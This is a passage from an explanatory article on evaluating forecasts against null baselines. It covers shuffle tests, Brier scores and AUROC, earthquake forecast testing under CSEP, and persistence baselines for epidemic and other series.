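|---|---|---|---|
| The original forecaster | 0.082 | 0.198 | 0.044 |
| 0.9 on the two yes questions, 0.6 on the rest | 0.29 | 0.386 | 0.022 |
| 0.2 on everything | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| The pundit | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The forecaster who says 0.9 and 0.6 ranks the questions perfectly. Only one placement in 45 does as well, so her p-value is the lowest these ten questions allow. She also beats her shuffle comfortably, but she would have scored better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. This is because she expects 6.6 incidents and only two occur. If she subtracted 0.46 from every forecast, her average would match the base rate and her score would fall to 0.078, slightly better than the original forecaster's.

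Measures of ranking can't detect this kind of error. A common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), is the chance that a randomly chosen yes case has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen no case. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. She scores a perfect 1, and the original forecaster scores 0.97.

The forecaster who says 0.2 on everything knows the base rate exactly and beats "always 50%" by a wide margin. But shuffling her ten identical forecasts changes nothing, so her score is the same as the shuffled score. Yates gives the example of loan defaults, where a banker could choose a much better constant than a layperson could. Comparing forecasts with their shuffled versions doesn't measure that knowledge, because every shuffle keeps the forecaster's own average.

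The pundit resembles Finley, whose tornado forecasts had 36% fewer errors than random forecasts with the same totals, but more errors than always forecasting "no tornado". Weather forecasters call this 36% the Heidke score, which is the skill score for yes/no forecasts when the reference forecast is a shuffle. Psychologists use the same formula, called Cohen's kappa, to measure how well two people agree.

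The covariance formula shows how both results can hold. The variance of Finley's forecasts accounts for 3.4 percentage points of the shuffle's error rate, and twice the covariance takes away only 1.9. Finley knew a good deal about which days were dangerous, but stating his forecasts as certainties added more error than that knowledge removed.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks better against a shuffle than against a constant. The covariance between her forecasts and the outcomes equals the variance of her forecasts, so she scores *b*(1 − *b*) − Var(*p*), while the constant scores *b*(1 − *b*) and the average shuffle scores *b*(1 − *b*) + Var(*p*). Her margin over the shuffle is therefore exactly twice her margin over the constant. Finley's forecasts, converted to probabilities, have a skill score of +0.14 against the constant and +0.25 against the shuffle.

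### What a shuffle must preserve

A shuffle should remove only the knowledge the evaluator wants to test. Shuffling across the whole set often removes more than that, so forecasters get credit for things anyone could have known.

Topic is the simplest example. The program in the previous section only sorted 100 questions into two groups and answered 50% for one and 5% for the other. Shuffling its answers across all 100 questions worsens its score from 0.149 to an average of 0.25, so the program appears to have considerable skill. Shuffling within each group shows no skill, because every answer in a group is the same and the score doesn't change.

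The same restriction weakens the result on the ten questions. Suppose that questions 1 to 5 concern software failures and questions 6 to 10 concern injuries caused by robots. Both incidents then fall in the software group, where there are only ten ways to place them. Two of these do as well as the real forecasts, so the p-value rises from 0.044 to 0.20. The average score of a shuffle improves from 0.198 to 0.142, and the forecaster's gain over it shrinks from 0.116 to 0.060. She gained the other 0.056 by knowing that software failures were more likely. In general, the total covariance is the average covariance within groups plus the covariance between the groups' averages, and a restricted shuffle removes only the covariance within groups.

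Forecasters often give probabilities that the same event will happen by several deadlines, such as 2027, 2028 and 2030. These probabilities must not fall as the deadline gets later, because an event that has happened by one deadline has also happened by every later one. An unrestricted shuffle will often put the highest probability on the earliest deadline, which makes the forecast incoherent and easy to beat. A fairer shuffle moves each event's whole set of probabilities to another event with the same deadlines.

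The time between a forecast and the outcome also matters, because forecasting a week ahead is usually easier than forecasting a year ahead. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) therefore shuffles only within each forecast horizon. It tests whether a measure of a data series' predictability matches how well models forecast that series, and mixing horizons could have created a match that reflected only how far ahead the forecasts were made.

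Dependence between questions distorts p-values the most. Suppose someone asks each of the ten questions in five slightly different wordings that always resolve the same way. This gives 50 questions with ten yes outcomes, and the Brier score is still 0.082. If the evaluator shuffles all 50 separately, there are about 10.3 billion ways to place the outcomes, and only 252 of them score 0.082 or better. The p-value falls from 0.044 to about 1 in 41 million, although the extra wordings add no new information. Shuffling the five copies of each question as a block restores the correct p-value of 0.044.

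Medical researchers face this problem when one patient supplies many recordings. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether AI models can read diagnoses from recordings of brain activity. For the task of telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, it shuffled diagnoses between participants and gave all of a person's recordings the same shuffled diagnosis. A related check on each participant's average gave an AUROC of 0.670, against 0.517 for the shuffles. Because the shuffles had a standard deviation of 0.106, the real score did not clearly beat them (p = 0.099). In another task, which shuffled within each patient, the standard deviation was only 0.010, and the real score of 0.793 beat all 100 shuffles.

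Forecasters who answer the same questions are often right and wrong together. An evaluator testing a group of them should therefore apply the same shuffle to every forecaster's answers, as *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) does for AI models that answer questions about images.

Comparing two forecasters requires a different method, based on the difference between their scores on each question. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out that most of the variation in Brier scores comes from some questions being harder than others. Two forecasters' separate confidence intervals can therefore look much the same even if one of them did better on every question. An evaluator can test the differences by randomly reversing their signs, as though the two forecasters had swapped forecasts on those questions. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons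 of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025), which compares AI weather models with conventional ones, reverses the signs in whole blocks of consecutive forecasts. For forecasts made *k* days ahead, it uses blocks of length 2*k*, because forecasts closer together than that may share errors.

### How the choice of shuffle changes the result

*Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on the shuffle. The researchers studied 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters and asked whether a simple statistical test could identify which corporate actions directly affect specific lines in a company's accounts. Experts had labelled the true pairs of actions and lines. The test had an AUROC of 0.658, which the researchers compared with the scores from eight kinds of shuffle, each repeated 400 times.

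Shuffling the experts' labels gave an average of 0.501, close to the 0.5 that most people would assume. Moving each company's actions to different dates, while keeping which companies took them, gave values as high as 0.556. Companies that take a given action differ from those that don't, even in quarters when nothing happens, and this difference alone helps identify some of the right pairs. The test's advantage over chance was therefore 0.157 when measured against the first shuffle and 0.102 against the highest value from the second.

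A shuffle can also leave too much of the real signal in place. Jonnalagedda and colleagues tested for effects over the four quarters after an action, so moving an action by one quarter left much of its real effect inside that window. The AUROC after such a shift was between 0.627 and 0.675, close to the unshifted result. It fell to around 0.5 only with shifts of five quarters or more, and they used shifts of at least that length for their main comparison. Similarly, when a trend moves slowly, swapping this month's forecast with last month's barely changes it, so a forecaster with real skill may appear to have none.

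The real test beat every one of these shuffles but, like Finley's forecasts, did worse than a base rate. The base-rate rule ignored the company data and scored each pair by how often experts had linked the same account line to other actions. It reached 0.860. The researchers do not treat this rule as a rival method, since it relies on the experts' other labels.

Different shuffles can test different hypotheses. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) examined whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities or only how hard a question is for language models in general. They asked 20 language models whether they could answer test questions, then checked whether they did. For each pair of models, they used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure whether the more confident model did better. The correlation averaged 0.037 on a set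 of general-knowledge questions.

When Moran and Whiting shuffled every model's confidence and results separately, the correlation was slightly lower than the real one, so the real correlation was small but statistically significant. They then kept each model's confidence paired with its own result and moved each pair to a different question. This preserved how closely each model's confidence matched its own results, but removed the models' shared tendency to find the same questions hard. The correlation was now clearly higher than the real one. They concluded that almost all of the models' apparent self-knowledge was shared. An evaluator who had used only the first shuffle could have reported significant evidence of self-knowledge.

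The same issue arises when an evaluator asks whether a forecaster adds anything to public information. Shuffling her forecasts across all questions breaks their link with that information as well as with the outcomes, so she gets credit for repeating public information. If a crowd forecast exists, the evaluator can instead shuffle only among questions to which the crowd gave similar probabilities. *When a High Score Is an Illusion* (2026) takes a related approach, comparing how far the forecast departs from a baseline with how far the outcome does.

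Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, tested this problem on image classifiers that use different parts of their network for different images, which engineers call routing. Researchers have asked whether routing helps predict a classifier's mistakes beyond what its stated confidence already shows. Liang and colleagues generated artificial mistakes from the confidence alone, so routing could add nothing. Comparisons with shuffled routing still showed a benefit in 308 of 1,920 cases. A more careful test, which reassigned routing only in ways that fitted the classifier's outputs, showed one in 30.

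Most of these false alarms came from how the researchers trained their small prediction programs, not from the shuffle. They kept the version with the best accuracy but then judged the programs by their probabilities. When they chose the version by log score instead, the ordinary shuffle gave 27 false alarms and the careful test gave 22. The ordinary shuffle was still testing the wrong thing in principle, because it broke the link between routing and confidence, but this made little difference in the experiment once versions were chosen by log score.

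### Repeating the fitting for every shuffle

If a forecasting system has learned from some of the outcomes, the evaluator shuffles the outcomes before training and repeats the whole process, including any adjustment of the probabilities. This shows how well the system would have done with only noise to learn from. Shuffling only the finished forecasts does not show this, because a flexible system can find patterns in noise during training.

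*Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) followed this procedure. It shuffled the severity scores among the patients 200 times, and each time chose the model's settings, trained the model and tested it from scratch.

Passaro, Haim and Stella (2026) also retrained their models in *How to predict creativity ratings from written narratives*. They predicted how creative human raters would find 1,029 short stories, using features such as the number of distinct words and the links between them. After they shuffled each feature separately, the correlation between predictions and ratings fell to about −0.02. The real models had smaller errors in all 70 comparisons, which is good evidence that the features carry some information. The reported p-value, below 0.001, is harder to interpret because the comparisons all use the same stories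 and so are far from independent. About 150 people wrote roughly seven stories each, and a shuffle that ignores this can't show whether the models predict differences between stories or only between writers.

### Averaging shuffles too early

A single shuffle is a noisy baseline. On the ten questions, it can score from 0.082 to 0.262, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging the scores of many shuffles reduces this noise. It is a mistake to average the shuffled probabilities before scoring them.

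Averaging *K* shuffled probabilities on each question pulls them all towards the forecaster's overall mean. Their variance falls to Var(*p*)/*K*, so the expected Brier score becomes

Var(*p*)/*K* + (mean *p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

With one shuffle this is 0.198. With ten it is 0.167, and with 100 it is 0.164, almost what answering 26% to every question would give. The evaluator has in effect replaced the shuffled predictions with a constant, which makes the null baseline look better than it should. With 100 shuffles, the forecaster's real gain of 0.116 appears to be only 0.082.

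Averaging 100 shuffles before scoring also makes the p-value too small, because it reduces the standard deviation of the baseline's scores from 0.05 to about 0.005. The forecaster's score is about 2.3 standard deviations better than the average score of proper shuffles, but over 16 better than the average score of the averaged ones. An evaluator who makes this mistake could therefore understate her skill while greatly overstating the evidence for it.

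Scoring each shuffle separately avoids both problems. *FORTE* (2026), a method for deciding which data a recommendation system can do without, uses shuffles to measure how much each kind of data contributes. It shows that the estimate from one shuffle is right on average, and that averaging the estimates from *R* shuffles divides the variance by *R* without changing the quantity being estimated.

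Other random choices in a baseline add uncertainty too. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a test for whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The test subtracts a baseline that depends on a random split of the data. Across repeated splits, that baseline varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled scores did. If the two sources of error are independent, the true spread is 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide as the spread from shuffling alone, and a result that looked significant may no longer be.

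### Small samples and the extra one

When there are too many possible shuffles to list, the evaluator draws *N* of them at random and counts the number *g* that do at least as well as the real forecasts. The usual p-value is

(*g* + 1) / (*N* + 1)

The extra one is the real assignment, which belongs in the count because it is another random assignment if the forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes. A forecaster who beat all 100 shuffles therefore has a p-value of 1/101, or 0.0099, the figure that the study of brain recordings reports for its task with 100 shuffles. Leaving out the real assignment would give her a p-value of zero, which would wrongly imply that chance could never do so well. On the ten invented questions, 999 random shuffles would include about 44 that matched the forecaster, giving a p-value of about 0.045. The full list of 45 placements needs no correction because it already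 includes the real one.

The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be, which matters when an evaluator runs several tests and needs a stricter threshold. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* ran six tests, so it lowered its threshold from 0.05 to 0.0083 to account for the extra chances of a lucky result. It used 1,000 shuffles, which allow a p-value as low as 0.001. With 100 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value would have been about 0.01, so no result could have passed.

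Running more shuffles can't make up for having too few questions. If only one of *n* questions resolves yes, shuffling can pair that outcome with only *n* forecasts, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/*n*. Even a perfect forecaster would then need at least 20 questions to reach 0.05. With two yes outcomes among ten questions, the minimum is 1/45, or 0.022, and with four among 20 it is 1/4,845. If every question resolves no, all shuffles score the same as the real forecasts, so the p-value is 1 however good the forecaster is.

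## Earthquake forecasts and their null models

Large earthquakes are rare, and one earthquake often triggers others nearby. Someone who raises an alarm after every large earthquake will therefore be right more often than chance, even with no other information. Seismologists have argued since the 1990s about which null baseline would expose such a method. Many of them now test forecasts through the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project with common rules for submitting and scoring forecasts.

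### How CSEP tests a forecast

CSEP divides a region into cells about 10 km across, and magnitudes into steps of 0.1. For each combination of cell and magnitude, forecasters state how many earthquakes they expect in a fixed future period. They register these numbers before the period begins, so they can't change a forecast or their definition of success once an earthquake has happened. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (Werner, Zechar and colleagues, 2010) describes the rules for Italy, where researchers submitted 18 forecasts for an experiment that began in August 2009.

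CSEP converts each expected number into probabilities with the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady rate. If a forecaster expects λ earthquakes, the probability of exactly *n* is λⁿe^(−λ) / *n*!. Her total is the sum of the log scores for all cells:

Σ (*n* ln λ − λ − ln *n*!)

If she expects 0.001 earthquakes in a cell, she loses 0.001 if the cell stays quiet and 6.9 if one earthquake strikes.

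Werner and colleagues tested 12 of the Italian forecasts against past earthquakes, and one received a log score of minus infinity for 1967–1976. That forecast came from the reference model for seismic hazard in Italy, which gave zero probability to earthquakes above magnitude 6.25 in one cell in western Sicily. An earthquake of magnitude 6.39 killed several hundred people there in 1968.

CSEP also checks whether each forecast is consistent with the data. The evaluator simulates earthquakes from the forecast's probabilities and rejects the forecast if the number, locations or magnitudes of the real earthquakes would be very unusual among the simulations. The forecast is the null hypothesis in these tests, so passing them is not evidence of skill. On data from 1988–1992, which included only three qualifying earthquakes, one Italian forecast passed the location test even though it scored slightly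 worse than a forecast that spread earthquakes evenly across the region.

### From a uniform rate to aftershock models

The even spread is part of what seismologists call the "model of least information", the simplest null baseline for a CSEP forecast. It assumes that earthquakes are equally likely everywhere, that they will occur at their past average rate, and that their magnitudes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law. In its standard form, this law makes earthquakes ten times rarer for each step of one unit in magnitude. Nandan, Ouillon and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting the full distribution of earthquake numbers is fair, robust and better*, calculate the expected number in each cell as

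(past earthquakes / number of cells) × (length of test period / length of past period)

The California grid has 7,682 cells. If 100 earthquakes had occurred there in 20 years, the baseline for the next five years would be 25 earthquakes spread evenly across the grid, or about 0.003 per cell (25 / 7,682).

Some places have more earthquakes than others, so a fairer reference uses a local base rate. Seismologists call this smoothed seismicity. They spread each past earthquake over the surrounding area and add up the contributions in each grid cell, often after removing aftershocks from the record. In the first large experiment of this kind, in California, a smoothed-seismicity model was the most informative entry. *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations* (Nandan, Ouillon and colleagues, 2019) reports that it did better than models that used mapped faults and measured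 strain in the Earth's crust.

A smoothed map still gives the same forecast the day before a large earthquake and the day after it. The standard remedy is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, in which every earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more in turn. The expected rate at a given time and place is

λ = μ + Σ *g*(time since each past earthquake, distance from it, its magnitude)

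Here μ is a background rate, and *g* is larger for stronger, nearer and more recent earthquakes. In one version that Nandan and colleagues fitted to California data, an earthquake adds about a fifteenth as much to the rate ten days later as one day later.

### Information gain per earthquake

Seismologists usually compare a forecast with a reference by the information gain per earthquake, which is the difference between their log scores divided by the number of earthquakes. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, give a formula that amounts to

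[Σ *n* (ln *a* − ln *u*) − (*A* − *U*)] / *N*

where *a* and *u* are the numbers that the forecast and the reference expect in a cell, *A* and *U* are their totals over all cells, and *N* is the number of earthquakes that occurred.

If one earthquake occurs in a cell where the forecast rate was ten times the uniform rate, and both models expected the same total number of earthquakes, the gain is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The second term of the formula stops forecasters from gaining by raising every rate. If ten earthquakes occur and the uniform model expects ten, a forecaster who multiplies every uniform rate by ten gains 2.3 per earthquake from the first term but loses (100 − 10) / 10 = 9 per earthquake from the second.

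Unlike a skill score, the gain has no fixed maximum. The Italian grid has 8,993 cells. If ten earthquakes strike ten different cells, a perfect forecast assigns one expected earthquake to each of those cells and none elsewhere. It gains ln(8,993 / 10) = 6.8 per earthquake over a uniform forecast of ten earthquakes. Dividing every cell into four would raise the maximum by ln 4, to 8.2. A gain of 2 therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the grid and the reference forecast.

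### Gains in Italy and California

Werner and colleagues found that three of their 12 forecasts predicted where earthquakes would strike in 1998–2002 less accurately than the uniform model, which assumes an even spread. Testing on past data should have favoured the forecasts, because researchers had fitted most of them to some of the same earthquakes.

Two of the three forecasts gave about half of the region an extremely low rate. In each of these cells, one forecast had a rate of about 10⁻⁸ earthquakes and the other about 10⁻¹⁵, compared with about 10⁻³ in the uniform model. A single earthquake in such a cell lowers the first forecast's log-likelihood by ln 10⁵ = 11.5 relative to the uniform model, and the second's by ln 10¹² = 27.6. Seven of the period's ten earthquakes struck where these forecasts had higher rates than the uniform model. To make up a deficit of 27.6 with seven earthquakes,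 a forecast would need rates about 50 times the uniform rate on average where they struck. Both forecasts scored below the uniform model because their rates were far too low where the other earthquakes struck.

Brehmer and colleagues tested daily-updated models that forecast the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in each grid cell in Italy over the next seven days. The test covered 262 such earthquakes from 2005 to 2020. The table shows the gain of one ETAS model, by Lombardi and Marzocchi, over four others.

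| Compared with | Gain per earthquake | Equivalent ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A second ETAS model | 0.253 | 1.29 |
| A short-term aftershock model | 0.925 | 2.52 |
| An average of the three models, weighted by past scores | 0.061 | 1.06 |
| An average weighted by logistic regression | −0.053 | 0.95 |

The last column is e raised to the power of the gain. All five models allow for aftershocks, so the gains are much smaller than they would be over a uniform model. The three individual models entered the Italian experiment in 2009, so their forecasts for the first four years of the test were not registered in advance.

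Nandan and colleagues report much larger gains for an ETAS model in California because they compared it with the uniform model. The ETAS model gained about 4.5 per earthquake in 1999 and 5.2 in 2010, years in which earthquakes of magnitude 7.1 and 7.2 set off many aftershocks. For each year they fitted the model only to earlier data, but they ran the tests when they already knew what had happened.

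### Why the uniform Poisson model is too easy to beat

Much of a gain like 5.2 can come from aftershocks, which seismologists already expect. Suppose the uniform model expects 0.05 earthquakes in a cell and a large earthquake sets off 50 there. Under the Poisson distribution, 50 is almost impossible, and the uniform model scores −298. A clustering model that gave exactly 50 earthquakes a chance of only 1 in 10,000 scores −9.2, a gain of 5.8 per earthquake. To get this gain, the clustering model only had to allow for aftershocks if a large earthquake happened, not predict the large earthquake itself.

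Clustering also makes totals vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, where the variance of a count equals its mean. Werner and colleagues counted Italian earthquakes in 20 five-year periods and found a mean of 8.55 and a variance of 23.73. About one period in 20 should have fallen outside the Poisson distribution's 95% range, but four did. A forecaster with the right average would therefore fail CSEP's test of totals too often. When Werner and colleagues used a distribution with a realistic spread, several forecasts that had failed the test passed it.

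Seismologists disagree about whether CSEP should score forecasts with the Poisson distribution. Nandan and colleagues call this improper because it treats a model that predicts clusters as if it predicted none. In the example of 50 aftershocks, if the clustering model also expects 0.05 earthquakes on average and the evaluator keeps only that average and assumes a Poisson distribution, the model also scores −298 and loses its gain. In the California tests, the same ETAS model did far better when Nandan and colleagues scored it with its full distribution of possible counts.

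Brehmer and colleagues defend the Poisson score for judging forecasts of expected earthquake counts. If the true average is μ and a forecaster states λ, her expected penalty is λ − μ ln λ plus a term that doesn't depend on λ. This is smallest when λ = μ, whatever the distribution of the counts, so the score is proper for averages. But a forecaster gets no credit for knowing how much the count varies around the average.

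Both arguments are correct, and they affect how to build the null baseline. An evaluator who scores a clustering model on its full distribution should give the uniform model a realistic spread too. Otherwise the gain mixes knowledge of where and when earthquakes will strike with the general knowledge that they cluster. A realistic spread in the totals is still not enough, because CSEP also treats neighbouring cells as independent. Molchan (2011), in *On the Testing of Seismicity Models*, considers that assumption reasonable for long-term forecasts only after aftershocks have been removed, and notes that seismologists have not agreed on a single way to remove them.

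### An alarm after every large earthquake

Some forecasters announce that an earthquake above some magnitude will strike within a certain area and time, rather than stating expected numbers of earthquakes. The best-known dispute over such alarms was about predictions that Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos issued in Greece, based on electrical signals in the ground. A journal devoted an issue to these predictions in 1996. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, report that the participants couldn't agree how many earthquakes the group had predicted, let alone whether the number was surprising.

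A common way to test earthquake alarms is to keep them fixed, shuffle the dates in the earthquake catalogue while leaving locations and magnitudes in place, and count how many of the shuffled earthquakes fall inside the alarms. Luen and Stark showed a flaw in this test by applying it to a rule that takes no skill. After every earthquake above a threshold magnitude, anywhere in the world, the rule predicts another at least as large within 50 km and 21 days. They didn't count an earthquake as a success if a larger one had struck nearby in the previous 21 days, so that ordinary aftershocks wouldn't inflate the result.

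| Period | Threshold | Earthquakes | Predicted by the rule | Most predicted in 1,000 shuffles | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 5.5 | 445 | 30 | 28 | below 0.001 |
| 2004 | 5.8 | 207 | 7 | 10 | 0.041 |
| 2000–2004 | 5.5 | 2,013 | 85 | 48 | below 0.001 |
| 2000–2004 | 5.8 | 996 | 29 | 19 | below 0.001 |

The rule would count as statistically significant in every row, although it predicted only 4% of the earthquakes in the largest sample. Its alarms covered less than 0.04% of the space and time that Luen and Stark studied. It reaches significance because real earthquakes cluster and shuffling removes that clustering. Like the shuffles in the previous section that removed too much, this shuffle breaks a pattern that anyone could have known about.

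Luen and Stark also object to keeping the alarms fixed when the earthquake catalogue is shuffled. The rule raises alarms in response to earthquakes, so if the earthquakes had struck on the shuffled dates, it would have raised different alarms.

Randomizing the alarms instead avoids that objection but can leave the baseline too weak. Shi, Liu and Zhang did this for China's official earthquake predictions of 1990–1998, which they divided into 3,743 cells per year. They compared the predictions with random alarms that were equally likely in every cell, and with random alarms that were more likely where earthquakes had been common. The second comparison removes the credit for knowing where earthquakes are common, but neither set of random alarms takes recent earthquakes into account. Shi, Liu and Zhang tried to address this by first removing aftershocks from the catalogue. Luen and Stark reply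 that conclusions often depend on how the evaluator removes them. The most common method deletes smaller earthquakes near each larger one, which can leave the remaining earthquakes more evenly spaced than independent events would be.

Yan Kagan and David Jackson, seismologists who developed the likelihood method that CSEP later adopted, tested alarms differently. They worked out each alarm's chance of success, usually from the historical earthquake rate, and calculated how often independent alarms with those chances would do as well as the real ones. The method allows for differences between active and quiet areas. Luen and Stark object that it still leaves out clustering and treats the alarms as fixed.

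Ignoring clustering can greatly change the p-value in small samples. Kossobokov and colleagues claimed to have predicted four of the five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more around the Pacific in 1992–1997, with a p-value below 0.01. They assumed that each earthquake independently had the same chance of falling inside an alarm. Four successes in five give a p-value below 0.01 only if that chance is less than about 22%. If clustering had doubled the chance from 22% to 44%, the p-value would have been 0.12.

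In the 1990s, Philip Stark proposed keeping the earthquake record fixed and comparing the forecaster's alarms with those of a simple automatic rule that tosses a biased coin after each large earthquake and raises an alarm only on heads. This rule is an informed baseline, meaning a mechanical forecast that uses the latest data. For a fair comparison, the two sets of alarms must match in total area and duration, since an alarm covering the whole world all the time would predict every earthquake. The evaluator can adjust the coin's bias to control how many alarms the rule raises, and repeat the tosses to see how much its success varies by luck.

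Kagan also used an automatic alarm to evaluate the Greek predictions, so the two sides were closer in practice than their arguments suggest. Stark's comparison is more useful for deciding whether to act on a forecaster's alarms. A method that only matches the rule may still beat a shuffled catalogue by a wide margin, but people could use the rule instead. Such a method could still be valuable if the earthquakes it predicts are the ones that strike without an earlier earthquake as a warning.

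### A neural network and a two-parameter model

The same problem arose when DeVries and colleagues (2018), researchers at Harvard and Google, trained a deep neural network to predict which cells around a large earthquake would have aftershocks. The network took 12 numbers describing the estimated stress change in each cell, and had six layers of 50 units and 13,451 adjustable parameters. It reached an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.58 for Coulomb stress, the usual physical measure. *Nature* ran a news headline that artificial intelligence "nails" aftershock predictions.

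Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, repeated the work and then replaced the network with a logistic regression on a single measure of stress. This two-parameter model also had an AUROC of 0.85. They pointed out that several of the same researchers had already reported about 0.85 for simple stress measures in 2017. The network's apparent advantage came from comparing it with a weak reference. *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019), a review, describes the 0.58 as close to random.

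Mignan and Broccardo then dropped stress altogether. They used only a cell's distance from the fault rupture, *r*, and the average distance that the fault had slipped, *d*, both in metres:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−[10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d*]))

For a slip of one metre, the model gives 71% at 10 km and 19% at 100 km. Its AUROC was 0.86, slightly higher than the network's. Slip is the same for every cell around a given earthquake, so the model ranks those cells only by distance. The network had learned little beyond the fact that aftershocks occur near the earthquake that causes them.

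Random guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5, is therefore a poor baseline for aftershock maps. *Assessing the predicting power of GPS data for aftershocks forecasting* (2023) reports an AUROC of 0.7 for the best version of a neural network that used GPS measurements of ground movement. That figure can't be compared directly with 0.86 because it comes from different earthquakes and a different test. Its baseline should be the AUROC that distance alone would get on the same cells.

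AUROC also did not show that all of these stress and distance models gave probabilities that were far too high. Only 5.4% of the cells that each model gave a probability above 50% had aftershocks. The probabilities were inflated because the training data contained equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks, whereas most real cells have none.

### Why CSEP's T-test finds too many differences

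After choosing a reference, a forecaster still has to check that her gain over it isn't luck. CSEP's early method treated one forecast as true and tested whether another had done better against it than chance would plausibly allow. Molchan showed that this test can reject each of two forecasts in favour of the other. Suppose forecast A puts 1.9% of 300 earthquakes in one cell and 0.1% in another, forecast B does the opposite, and they agree everywhere else. If the two cells then have equal numbers of earthquakes, the test rejects A in favour of B and B in favour of A.

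CSEP later adopted a T-test, which divides the information gain per earthquake by an estimate of its standard error. Brehmer and colleagues checked it with two artificial forecasts of equal skill. For each day, they randomly assigned one of two real Italian forecasts to the first artificial forecast and the other to the second. The T-test gave a significant difference in 46.5% of 400 repetitions, when it should have done so in about 10%.

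The test goes wrong because it underestimates how much the gain can vary by chance. It calculates the variation only from cells and days with earthquakes, although the gain also depends on the number of earthquakes forecast for the other cells and days. It also treats earthquakes as independent evidence, when dozens may belong to one sequence that a single forecast happened to predict well. In the Italian data, each earthquake counts seven times because a new seven-day forecast begins every day. When Brehmer and colleagues used only the forecasts issued on Mondays, the T-test still found a difference in 53% of cases, so this overlap is not the main cause.

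They recommend replacing it with the Diebold–Mariano test, which economists developed for comparing forecasts. The evaluator adds up the score differences over all cells for each day, averages the daily totals, and divides that average by a standard error that allows for correlation between nearby days. In the simulations, this test gave false alarms at about the intended rate.

The correction changes which of the Italian results are significant. The average weighted by logistic regression beat Lombardi and Marzocchi's ETAS model by 0.053 per earthquake. This gain is 5.3 standard errors under the T-test, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation, but 1.2 under the Diebold–Mariano test, with a one-sided p-value of 0.12. All ten pairs of the five models differ significantly under the T-test, but only seven do under the Diebold–Mariano test. The ranking of the models is the same under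 both tests because they use the same differences in scores.

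## No-change baselines in epidemic, conflict and financial forecasting

People who forecast next week's epidemic deaths, next month's war deaths or tomorrow's trading losses usually have a recent figure to start from. A persistence forecast predicts that the next value will equal the last one. It is an informed baseline, as is an automatic alarm after every large earthquake.

Persistence is hard to beat when each value closely resembles the one before. Suppose a series has no trend, a variance of σ², and a correlation of ρ between one value and the next. Predicting the long-run mean every time gives a mean squared error of σ², while persistence gives

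2σ²(1 − ρ)

Persistence is therefore the better baseline when ρ is above 0.5. At ρ = 0.9, its error is 80% lower than the mean's. A forecast partway between the last value and the mean can do better than either, with an error of σ²(1 − ρ²), but the evaluator needs enough data to estimate ρ. The correlation usually falls as the gap between values grows, so persistence tends to be a stronger baseline for tomorrow than for next year.

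No-change forecasts also miss regular seasonal changes. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse company data, includes 44 series with December results. The intervals of a no-change forecast contained only 15 of those results because of the holiday rise. Forecasters usually correct for this by repeating the value from the same month a year earlier, but the agents had data for only one year.

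### Adding a spread to the last value

A persistence forecast is a single number, so the evaluator has to add a spread to compare it fairly with a probability forecast. The natural way to do this is to use the sizes of past changes. Suppose a state reported 200 deaths last week, and its ten previous week-to-week changes, ignoring direction, were 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 25, 30, 40 and 60. Half of them were 20 or less, so a 50% interval runs from 180 to 220. Eight of the ten were 30 or less, so an 80% interval runs from 170 to 230.

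These intervals are slightly too narrow because ten changes are a small sample. With *n* past changes, conformal prediction corrects this by using the change ranked (*n* + 1) × 0.8, rounded up, instead of *n* × 0.8. Here that is the ninth smallest change, 40, so the 80% interval widens to between 160 and 240. The 1 added to *n* plays the same role as in the p-value of a permutation test. The correction works if past and future changes were equally likely to occur in any order, which is doubtful in an epidemic that rises and falls in waves.

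*Report the Floor* tested a baseline of this kind on one-step-ahead forecasts of 2,217 real series and found that it performed much better than its rarity in recent research would suggest. Surprisingly few participants in the 2024 VN1 forecasting competition beat even the plain no-change model, according to Foresight (2025), a journal for forecasting practitioners.

### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

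The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from research teams for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Its baseline used the previous week's reported deaths as the median and based the spread on past weekly changes. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared this baseline with 27 other models over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. One of the 27 was an ensemble that combined all eligible forecasts, at first by taking their mean and later their median.

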